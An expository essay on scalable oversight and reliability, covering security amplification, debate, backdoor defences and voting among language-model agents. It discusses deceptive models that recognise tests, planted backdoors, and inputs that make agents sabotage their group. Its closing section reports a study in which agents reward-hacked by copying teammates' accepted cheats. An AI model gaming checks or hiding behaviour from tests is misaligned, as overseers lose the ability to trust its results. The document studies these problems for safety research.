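Christiano had once suggested training a large ensemble of models, perhaps a million, and comparing their predictions to expose the untrustworthy ones. A single model might represent the whole ensemble implicitly, which would avoid a millionfold increase in cost. By the time of his exchange with Yudkowsky, he had become pessimistic about this use of redundancy and more optimistic about proving that a model behaves well and about understanding its internal workings. He was still considering adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and then trains the model on them.

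He did not withdraw the three-agent vote, and his remark about randomness inside models still left a role for ensembles. But he also described using unreliable agents in another way, with an amplified agent testing whether a newly trained model is dangerous. A 10% failure rate in the tester is very different from a 10% chance of catastrophe, because the developers can repeat the test, and a single success exposes a dangerous model. If failures were independent, six tests in a row would miss the danger only one time in a million. But every test would still miss a danger that the tester systematically overlooks.

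Christiano later separated the problem of rare catastrophes from the problem of overseeing difficult tasks. In what he called the low-stakes setting, no small group of decisions can do serious damage, so developers have time to notice bad behaviour and retrain the model. When a single decision can be catastrophic, a low average error rate is not enough. Daniel Ziegler described his team's work on rare catastrophes in AXRP's *17 - Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). The team used adversarial training to try to make a model extremely reliable at a simple task that shared some features with the dangerous situations they expected from future AI.

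The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, has since explored estimating the chance of catastrophe directly. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a deceptive model that is very good at recognising when its developers are testing it. Adversarial training would probably never catch such a model. But the model would still have a tiny probability of misjudging its situation and misbehaving during a test, usually a higher probability than a benign model would have. Even an imperfect estimate could expose the model if it detected this difference, without producing an example of bad behaviour.

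Such estimates would also help establish whether an agent is reliable enough for voting to work. With ordinary sampling, it takes about 90,000 independent runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that bad behaviour is rarer than one in 30,000. For one in 300 million, it takes about 900 million runs. A model that can recognise tests could pass them all.

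## Inputs on which an agent always fails

Voting among copies of an agent cannot help with an input that makes every copy fail. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of a clever argument that persuades an agent to sabotage the group it works for. If ten copies read the argument, all ten will try to sabotage the group. He calls such an input an attack. Security amplification is the task of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

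### Measuring security by the attacker's effort

Christiano first described the problem in October 2016. The designer starts with an agent A and has to build a slower system A⁺ for which bad inputs are much harder to find. Christiano thought this difficulty was a more meaningful measure than how common bad inputs are. If the search is hard enough, nobody will come across a bad input in practice, however many exist.

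Each round of amplification has to multiply the attacker's work. If finding an attack takes one day at the start and each round doubles that time, an attacker needs about 2,900 years after 20 rounds. If each round only adds a day, the attacker needs three weeks.

The starting agent must already be fairly secure, and Christiano thought a careful human would qualify. But trickery, threats or even a bug in the user interface can make people behave badly, and an agent trained to imitate people or win their approval inherits these weaknesses. Training that optimizes strongly for approval is likely to find them. The designer must also remove weaknesses without knowing what they are, because the system should be safe from attackers cleverer than its designers. Security amplification removes only the weaknesses that came from the human. Flaws that training introduces need a separate solution.

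### Meta-execution

Christiano proposes meta-execution, which divides a question among many copies of an agent so that no copy has to see all of it. The basic unit is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. For example, a list of numbers can be written as "the list with first element [a] and remaining elements [b]", where [a] points to a number and [b] points to a shorter list of the same kind.

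1. The system stores the input as a tree of messages. It then asks one copy, "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The copy sees these words but not what the pointers lead to.
2. The copy can follow a pointer to see one more message, create another copy, send a copy a message and read the answer, or give its own reply and stop.
3. Every copy that receives a message works in the same way. The sender gives it part of a fixed budget of operations, so the process has to end.
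4. The first copy's reply is also a message with pointers. The system turns it into an action by asking small questions about it, such as what its first character is, and if necessary it goes down to questions with yes/no answers.

To add a thousand numbers, a copy could ask a second copy for the total of [b], then ask a third to add [a] to that total. The second copy does the same with its shorter list, so no copy has to deal with more than two numbers.

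The attacker controls the original input, but most copies of the agent read only what other copies have written. To reach them, the attacker needs an input that leads well-meaning copies to write the attack themselves. Christiano hoped this would be much harder than attacking one agent directly. He considered three kinds of attack.

### A magic phrase

Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire", or even thinks of it. In meta-execution, one copy of the agent might see only "the sentence with list of words [x]". A separate copy represents each word. It has seen only that word, and it answers questions about it. Together the copies can work out that the sentence asserts that [x] has property [y], that [y] means not having property [z], and so on. The system can then use the sentence's meaning even though no copy has read the whole sentence.

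The copies still have to write to each other, and one of them might produce the phrase. Christiano suggested that they choose their wording partly at random, so that an attacker cannot force any particular unusual phrase to appear. If each message then had a one in 10 million chance of containing the phrase, it would appear in about 0.1% of runs of a computation with 10,000 messages. Meta-execution would thus turn a failure that happens every time into an occasional one, which a vote among several runs can make rarer.

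This works only if the phrase is rare. If the agent fails whenever it thinks of the words "one more", the copies will keep producing them by accident. Christiano considered such an agent too insecure to start with.

### An unreasonably compelling argument

An argument may also convince an agent of something false. Hiding individual words does not help, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano hoped that copies could judge it in outline. For example, a copy can tell that "every [a] is a [b], and [x] is an [a], so [x] is a [b]" is valid without knowing what the letters stand for.

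If the agent is still misled, a single step may contain something unreasonably convincing. Another round of amplification can break that step into smaller ones. The outline itself may also be misleading. The agent could then examine an outline of how it judged the first outline, but that outline might mislead it too, and so might every later one. If a false argument can mislead the agent at every level, the system's security is limited by how hard that argument is to find, no matter how many rounds follow.

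Christiano could not think of a plausible example. He was also unsure whether such an argument would count as an attack, since the agent would approve of its own reasons for believing it at every level. He thought it much more likely that copies could not judge arguments in outline at all and would have to read them directly. That seems right for most arguments about what to do, which depend on the strength of the evidence and are rarely syllogisms.

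### A broken intuition

Some judgements take a person a few seconds and cannot be divided into smaller steps. Most may be sound, but an attacker can build a case that depends on an unsound one. Christiano's example is someone who panics when considering a thought experiment about simulations and torture, and gives an irrational answer.

The copies cannot look inside the intuition, but they can change how they use it. They can ask the same question while randomly varying many details, or look for reasons the intuition might be unreliable in this case. They can also treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among others, so that no single thought experiment settles the matter. If the intuition passes all these tests, Christiano thought it was no longer clear why anyone should call it a weakness.

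He believed that people could test these ideas by playing the part of the copies, and his own experiments with meta-execution in a programming project had made him more optimistic. But he later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the general approach plausible, but it had become clear that meta-execution could not work on its own.

### How complex an attack has to be

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano tried to make the argument more precise. He imagined choosing questions at random, using any strategy that is not actively malicious, and defined the complexity of a question Q as

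k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability of choosing Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about 10 bits. If every question above some level breaks down into simpler ones, and every question below that level is safe, the group can handle questions that would be attacks on a single agent.

A subquestion is simpler than the original question if the random process is more likely to produce it. Suppose that half the time the process picks a question and then one of its N subquestions. A subquestion's probability is then at least 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it. For example, "When did [a] happen?" can come from asking whether [a] helped to cause the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If N is 16 and 100 equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion, it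 is at least 100/32, or about three, times as likely as any one of them, and therefore simpler. If only ten questions lead to it, the formula does not guarantee that it is simpler. For that guarantee, each subquestion has to leave out at least five bits of information about the question it came from, because 2 × 16 is 2⁵.

Christiano also estimated how many simple questions people could check for attacks. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds can produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people can produce 2 million. He thought that if they concentrated on suspicious questions, they could match a search through 10⁸ random ones. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack on a careful person, and unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He was certain that his definition of complexity was not the right one, so these figures mainly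 show what a finished argument would have to establish.

The system also loses some of its abilities when questions are broken up. A translator who never sees a whole sentence translates it badly, and after enough rounds the system may retain no knowledge of French and only be able to suggest a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss, and his plan in effect replaces the human with an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of this overseer could still learn whatever else they needed from outside sources.

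### What is lost in small pieces

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Half of it went to the cryptographer Wei Dai, who had also proposed the translation example. Dai argued that the system would lose its corrigibility as well as its French. The copies are supposed to be corrigible, which roughly means that they try to help the user and keep the user in control. People know how to do this much as they know a language. They can use the knowledge when they consider a whole request in context, but they cannot write it down as rules.

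An overseer who sees only fragments would therefore take requests too literally and would often miss a sentence's second meaning. Learning from outside experts brings back the original problem, because an attack hidden in large pieces of a problem may corrupt the expert who sees them. But small pieces will not draw out everything the expert knows.

Christiano replied that many of the resulting mistakes would be failures of competence. Dai had described an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into the user's bank, unaware that the user would object. In Christiano's view, this AI is incorrigible only if it keeps the hacking secret to avoid being corrected. He hoped for agents that never hide their actions for that reason and are competent enough to let people correct their other mistakes. This standard leaves the fragments less to preserve, but the copies must still recognise when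 an action would take control away from the user, and Dai argued that this too takes context.

Christiano had to lower his goals for security amplification because of an earlier comment by Dai, although he believed the scheme was still viable in a slightly different form.

### Groups that misbehave although their members do not

Another $3,000 of the prize went to the commenter eric_langlois, who argued that the group as a whole would remain open to attack. Meta-execution is Turing complete, so with suitable instructions it can carry out any computation. One pointer can lead to a program's data and another can mark the current position in it, while the copies follow simple rules to update both. An attacker might therefore hide a program in the input and get the copies to run it without any of them seeing enough to know what it does.

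A group of copies need not have this weakness, but computing systems acquire it very easily. In return-oriented programming, a well-known kind of attack, hackers take over software by stringing together fragments of its own code. William Saunders, another participant in the discussion, added that small pieces may make such an attack harder to notice. If so, using small pieces would make each copy safer but the whole group less safe.

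Running an attacker's program is dangerous because the result could become the group's decision, though the group could instead report the result without acting on it. Christiano described the comment as a reason to expect security amplification to be harder than it seems. In the same discussion, another reader imagined an attacker who gives the early, weak agents slightly distorted ideas about the world. These ideas would have no effect until many rounds later, when the agents had become powerful enough to act on them.

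A later commenter on Christiano's original proposal compared it to building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents and doubted that the bureaucracy would behave well. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection. Christiano had conceded the point in *Universality and security amplification*, where he named two ways such a bureaucracy could behave badly.

Ideas that spread well through the group may begin to pursue goals of their own. Christiano thought reliability and security amplification could probably deal with this, because they can be applied to groups as well as individuals.

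The group may also build a harmful plan from harmless steps. One copy asks, "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" If the description is slightly wrong, the answer may include preventing the user from correcting it. Christiano recommended asking instead what to do given that the description is only a best guess. The humans who direct the copies would have to recognize such traps, and he expected this to go well only if researchers understood much better what makes a group incorrigible.

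Dai and Saunders misunderstood this example when they first read it. Dai had assumed that a description of the user's values would include any uncertainty about them, and that the second question would take this into account. Christiano replied that the copies also have to remember that the description is supposed to be of the user's own values, or they will see no point in learning more about what the user wants. Copies that see one sentence at a time are likely to miss the difference too, since two careful readers missed it with the whole article in front of them.

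### A judge who is wrong on unknown questions

Debate is another way to use human judgement on problems that are too large for people to check. Two AI systems argue about a claim, and a human answers the few small questions that the dispute depends on. If people are systematically wrong about some questions, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards those questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a rule that makes this harder, assuming that the human answers at most a fraction ε of all questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones. Here ε is a share of questions, which the human may get wrong every time, whereas in von Neumann's theory it was the chance that a gate fails in any one operation.

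One debater, Alice, tries to show that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Irving's rule lets Bob choose at most a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human's answers to them with any answers he likes.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so the human is wrong on at most ten and Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's claim is false and her case relies on the human's mistakes, Bob can correct those mistakes, and her case no longer holds. As long as Bob can find the mistakes, nobody has to identify them in advance to protect the human from being misled.

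The drawback is that Alice may lose when she is right. If her argument needs five answers that must all be correct, Bob can overwrite one of them and win. She needs an argument that still works after any ten changes. If each of 21 questions separately indicates whether her claim is true, and the human answers them all correctly, a majority of 11 still supports her after Bob reverses ten. If the human's own ten mistakes may also fall among the relevant questions, she needs 41 of them. Like the adversary in Gál's circuits, Bob can choose which errors to introduce but not how many.

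Choosing the set is difficult in practice because Bob cannot list every question whose answer he would overwrite. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The organisers reset Cliff before each question and ask whether Bob would overwrite the answer. They also try Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he does not say yes too often. But Cliff has to work out much of Bob's strategy before the debate begins, which could be very hard.

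### Which questions to count

The fraction ε also depends on how often each question comes up, either among the questions people normally answer or among those trained debaters put to the judge. Irving warned that the two could be very different. If debaters learn to ask strange questions that make up less than 1% of ordinary ones, a judge can be right on 99% of ordinary questions and wrong on every question in the debate. The organisers can observe what trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that the judge usually answers those questions correctly.

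Two papers give reasons to doubt that assumption. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) concludes that training pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias*, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no known correct answers to compare with the human's. He also doubted that many true claims have arguments that survive Bob's changes. His analogy replaces the human with an oracle that reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether one program stops, and Alice cannot prove it herself. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to this program, so Bob can overwrite all of them.

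The same thing happens in the example above if there are a million questions instead of 1,000. Bob can then overwrite 10,000 answers, so Alice needs at least 20,001 relevant questions even if the human makes no mistakes about them. Few claims have that many separate pieces of evidence.

Irving replied that teams of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers. Comparing these with the usual answers gives a rough estimate of ε if the distribution of questions is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful for their work, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by how much error developers can tolerate, not by how often people are wrong. He did not directly address the analogy with the oracle, which seems to show that the rule suits claims with many separate sources of support and that narrow claims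 need a smaller ε.

### Replacing one question with random ones

For some mathematical functions, a program can avoid its own systematic errors almost completely. Feigenbaum et al. call a function random-self-reducible if one can efficiently compute its value for any input from its values for one or more random inputs. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld used this property to correct programs that always give wrong answers for certain inputs.

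The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Rearranging gives

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Suppose a program is meant to compute f(x), the last two digits of 7x, for whole numbers x from 0 to 99. It is right on 95 of the 100 inputs but always wrong on the other five, including 12. Running it on 12 a thousand times and taking a majority vote gives the same wrong answer.

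1. Pick a random number r, say 45, and add it to 12 to get 57.
2. Ask the program for f(57) and f(45). It answers 99 and 15.
3. Subtract 15 from 99 to get 84, which is the correct value of 7 × 12.

With r = 90, the sum is 102, which is 2 modulo 100. The program gives 14 for f(2) and 30 for f(90). Subtracting gives 14 − 30 = −16, and adding 100 gives 84 again.

Because r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so is x + r. The program therefore has a 5% chance of getting each of the two questions wrong, and the result is wrong at most 10% of the time. This holds for every x, including the five inputs on which the program always fails. Attempts with new values of r are independent, so the user can now take a majority vote. The majority of three attempts is wrong at most 2.8% of the time, and the majority of 11 at most 0.03%. The same argument works as long as the program is wrong on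 fewer than a quarter of its inputs.

The user also has to know that the program is right on most inputs. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld combined the corrector with a tester that checks this. Both work with any desired level of confidence. For a linear function, part of the test is to pick random x and y and check whether the program's answers satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

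The method has the two properties that Christiano and Irving were looking for. It corrects errors without locating them, and it settles which distribution of questions to use, because an attacker who chooses x has no influence on how x + r is distributed. An error rate measured on random inputs therefore applies to every question the program receives.

### Why ordinary questions lack this structure

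Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, extended the idea to machine-learning models with backdoors, hidden flaws planted by an attacker. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that detects fraudulent returns with 90% accuracy. The seller has built in a backdoor that makes any return look honest if the address is written in a slightly different way, known only to the seller. Earlier work had shown that such backdoors can be impossible to detect without breaking standard encryption.

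The subtraction trick fails even for simple models of this kind when inputs must lie within a limited range, because x − r may fall outside that range and its distribution depends on the x the attacker chose. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a line through x. Each point by itself is uniformly distributed over the allowed range, so the model is probably accurate there. If the true answers are close to a linear function, the line through the model's two answers predicts the answer at x. Repeating this and taking the median prediction removes the effect of occasional bad points.

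The method loses accuracy because small errors at the two points become larger at x. For a model with n inputs, the error grows by a factor proportional to n. When n is 100, the basic version of the method can guarantee an answer within 1 unit of the right value only if the model is accurate to within 0.0005 units on most points.

The defence assumes nothing about the attacker's model except its average accuracy, which the buyer can check. It also requires the correct answers to follow a known simple pattern, such as a straight line or a polynomial. Nobody knows of such a pattern for questions like whether a bridge design is safe or whether an AI system's research plan is honest, so the buyer cannot disguise these questions by adding a random one and then subtracting its answer.

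An agent that always fails on a question may also fail on slight variations of it, so asking those variations does not solve the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt a model's answers to every input near a chosen one while barely changing its average accuracy. Christiano's proposal to vary the details of a thought experiment has the same weakness. If the agent fails because a story involves torture, it will also fail on variations that keep the torture and change other details.

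His subquestions come closer to a random self-reduction, because each one has to omit some information about the original question. But with 16 subquestions, he required each to omit only about five bits. In the linear example, x + r reveals nothing about x, so an attacker cannot use x to steer it. A useful subquestion about a bridge has to reveal something about that bridge, and whoever chose the design can influence what it reveals.

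## Tests of voting with language models

Experiments with language models have tested several of von Neumann's assumptions. When every step of a task has one correct answer that the model usually finds, voting can keep a computation free of mistakes for more than a million steps. On ordinary tests, however, different models tend to fail on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer, so voting removes far fewer errors than it would if they failed independently. AI agents that see each other's work can also copy each other's cheating.

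### A million steps without an error

The clearest success comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that errs once in a thousand moves has less than a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ chance of getting them all right. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution by themselves rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks.

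Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to separate calls of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call receives the previous move, the current position and a procedure to follow. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the procedure is to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it is to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The call returns the next move and the resulting position. Every step works as follows:

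1. The system asks for at least three answers to the same prompt.
2. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or in the wrong format.
3. It counts identical answers and keeps asking until one answer leads every other by k votes. In the experiment, k was 3.
4. It passes the winning position on to the next step.

Suppose an answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

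1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 90% and k is 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 730 steps, and each step takes 3.7 answers on average. A fixed vote among five answers uses more answers and is wrong 0.86% of the time, about six times as often as the race. The race is more efficient because it stops early when answers agree and collects more only when they don't.

A task of s steps takes about

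s × k / (v(2p − 1))

calls, where v is the share of answers that the system keeps. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of s. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a lead of three gives at least a 95% chance of completing a million steps without error. A billion steps need a lead of four, and a trillion need five. The total cost is therefore of order s log s, like the number of gates in multiplexing, and for the same reason.

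The overhead is about three calls per step, a tiny fraction of what multiplexing needs, mostly because ordinary software counts the votes and almost never fails.

Splitting the task into single moves is essential. If each call made 10,000 moves, two answers would match only if all 10,000 moves matched. At an error rate of 0.1% per move, the formula for longer subtasks gives a cost more than 10,000 times higher than for single moves.

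### Errors that came back

The full run finished without an error. Before it, Meyerson and colleagues checked for recurring errors by asking the model about the same 10,000 random steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. This is weak evidence that the errors are independent. At an error rate of 0.1%, the model would make only about ten errors each time, so even if a fifth of them recurred, there would be a one-in-ten chance of seeing no overlap.

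The full run did contain recurring errors. If errors had been independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps, but without the rule for discarding answers, both were wrong on many more. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. One long answer became muddled early on and repeated the same arguments until it ran out of space. Long answers were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it removed some of the cases where both answers were wrong.

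Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The agents received each peg as a list of disks with the top disk last. Some read one list from the wrong end, so they thought the top disk was 14 rather than 2 and moved disk 13 onto it. They then disagreed about where disk 13 belonged in the list, which split the wrong votes between two candidates. The right answer won, but if most answers had contained the same mistake on even one of the million steps, collecting more votes would not have corrected it.

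### What the puzzle supplied

The Towers of Hanoi met most of the theory's assumptions by design. The prompt contained a correct procedure, so the model didn't have to discover one. Every step had exactly one correct answer, so software could count matching answers. On almost every step, the model was right much more than half the time. Meyerson and colleagues also knew the correct moves, so they could measure p in advance and choose k accordingly. They acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether models can carry out a long plan, separately from whether they can devise one.

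In a smaller experiment on multiplication, agents also did the planning. Some agents split a problem into two simpler ones and proposed a way to combine the results, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This relaxes the assumption that the procedure is known, but each multiplication problem still has one correct answer.

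In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) applied voting to less tidy work: processing financial documents, routing customer requests and analysing contracts. Their system asks several different models, groups answers by meaning instead of exact wording, and adds voters when a vote is close. They report 3.4 errors per million actions, about 14,700 times fewer than for an agent that errs 5% of the time. Their mathematical argument assumes that errors are independent and that wrong answers rarely match. Other researchers have tested both assumptions on questions with known answers and found that neither holds well.

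### Asking the same model again

"Independent errors" can mean either that repeated answers from one model to the same question are independent, or that different models fail on different questions.

The first is true almost by construction, because the model draws new random numbers for every answer. But systematic errors recur whatever the random numbers are.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how often repetition helps. They gave 28 models four kinds of yes/no task:

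- deciding whether evidence supports a claim (400 items)
- checking solutions to maths problems, half of which contained a planted arithmetic error (400 items)
- reviewing short programs, some with a planted bug (357 items)
- telling true answers from common misconceptions (400 items)

Each model judged every item four times, once with randomness set to zero and three times with a moderate amount, for a total of 174,384 votes.

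Li and Hai model each vote as determined by a hidden score, which is partly shared between voters and partly the voter's own. The correlation between two voters' scores, called the latent correlation ρ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if equally accurate voters always err together. For repeated answers from one model, the median ρ was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority of three such answers reduced the average loss by only 0.001, on a scale where a judge that rejects everything has a loss of 1.

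In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, most errors were slips on steps that the model usually got right, and a slip is unlikely to happen twice. The agents also wrote out their reasoning before answering, which probably made their answers vary more by chance than a bare yes or no does. Whether repetition works therefore depends on how many of a model's errors are slips and how many are mistakes it makes consistently.

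### Different models on the same questions

Using different models helps more, but their errors are still far from independent. Li and Hai found an average ρ of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones between openly available models from different families. They excluded pairs in which a model approved or rejected nearly everything, because the correlation can't be estimated from such votes.

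A positive ρ puts a floor under the error rate of a majority vote. As voters are added, the parts of their scores that belong to them alone average out, but the shared part stays. The majority is wrong whenever the shared part is bad enough to make a typical voter more likely wrong than right. If each voter is right with probability p > 1/2, the error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The table applies the formula to voters of equal accuracy.

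| One voter's error rate | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2% | 13.9% | 17.9% |
| 5% | 0.13% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.13% | 0.56% |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.6, a vote among infinitely many voters who each err 5% of the time still produces about 17,000 errors per million questions. Business tasks might have a lower correlation, but it would have to be very low for voting to reduce a 5% error rate to 3.4 errors per million. Correlations also vary widely around the averages, depending on the pair of models. For voters who are right 80% of the time, the middle 90% of the measured correlations imply that even infinitely many voters would leave between 21% and 90% of a single voter's errors.

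### The same wrong answer

As with plurality gates, wrong voters do less damage if they choose different answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

On Helm, a Stanford collection with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a collection from the AI platform Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random. With three wrong options, a rate of 60% would result if about three-quarters of all wrong answers went to the same option, which would make a question with four options behave almost like one with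 two.

Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture or were more accurate. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 for sharing a company. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer who picks models from different companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

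Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure compares their actual agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

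For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of ten-option questions should agree about 64.4% of the time. If they agree 75% of the time, their similarity is about 0.30. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this. Mistakes in the official answers could explain some of it, because accurate models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together. But they are unlikely to explain the agreement among weaker models, which is also well above chance.

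Goel and colleagues used nine language models as judges and found that each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after correcting for accuracy. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small model had scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

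### Fifteen models and Colombian law

A test of newer models shows these correlations clearly. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while an equal vote among all 15 was right on 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

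The majority vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, which were right 74.6% of the time on average, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. A majority of 15 independent voters with that average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, so correlation lowered the vote's accuracy by about 14 percentage points. The vote also gave the weakest model, which was right 57.7% of the time, the same weight as the strongest.

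They also point out that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, and infer that the group collectively knew the answers. But this figure alone is little evidence of what the models knew, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right on 98.7% of questions.

Some of the shared errors came from the questions. At least two of the ten hardest referred to an official resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models to have seen. All the voters lacked the same information, so voting could not supply it.

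### What better voting can recover

A simple majority is rarely the best rule if the organiser knows how often each model errs and how harmful each kind of error is. Li and Hai used half of their items to choose how many approvals a committee should require, then tested the choice on the other half. If approving a bad item is very harmful, for example, the committee may need six approvals out of seven instead of four.

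Simple majorities had an average loss of 60.25 on the study's scale. Choosing the threshold from individual error rates, as if the voters were independent, reduced this to 52.50. Using the measured correlations as well reduced it to 50.77. The total reduction was about 16%, and less than a fifth of it came from modelling the correlations. Knowing the correlations was much more useful for predicting a committee's performance than for improving it.

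Another approach is to read the voters' arguments. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) split each agent's reasoning into steps and merged the steps that agents had in common. Where the agents diverged, an auditing model compared the next few steps of each branch and picked the better-supported one. They trained the auditor on examples in which the popular branch was sometimes wrong, so that it would not simply follow the majority.

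A majority vote always fails when the majority is wrong and a minority is right. The auditor picked the right answer in 65% of these cases on school-level maths problems and 82% on competition problems. Overall accuracy rose by only about 3.2 percentage points on average, partly because such cases are a limited share of all questions. Asking a model to choose the best complete answer did about as well as voting. The experiments used small models and maths problems, whose steps are relatively easy to check. The method also can't help when no agent finds the right answer.

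Differences between models can also improve training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, in 12 pairs, on 15 tasks. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points on average. They gained more when the two models' mistakes had been less similar. This is encouraging for methods in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one, but models' mistakes are becoming more similar, which would reduce the benefit.

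### Cheating that spreads through contact

Errors can also become correlated because agents influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is checked.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the expected wrong answer.

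Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read the code their teammates had submitted and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose three agents each cheat 7% of the time. If they work separately, two or more of them cheat 1.4% of the time. If each can then see the others' accepted work and copies a cheat 94% of the time, two or more cheat almost 20% of the time. That is about the chance that at least one of them cheats at the start, so the vote no longer protects against cheating.

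Vaid tested several ways to stop the spread:

- **Rejecting the cheat.** An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated.
- **Reversing an acceptance.** A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.
- **Warnings from honest agents.** After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted.

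Agents seem to treat the label partly as permission to cheat. A sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat, even though no teammate had cheated. The record also shows agents how to cheat. When lone agents saw a working cheat without being told where it came from, the number who cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60.

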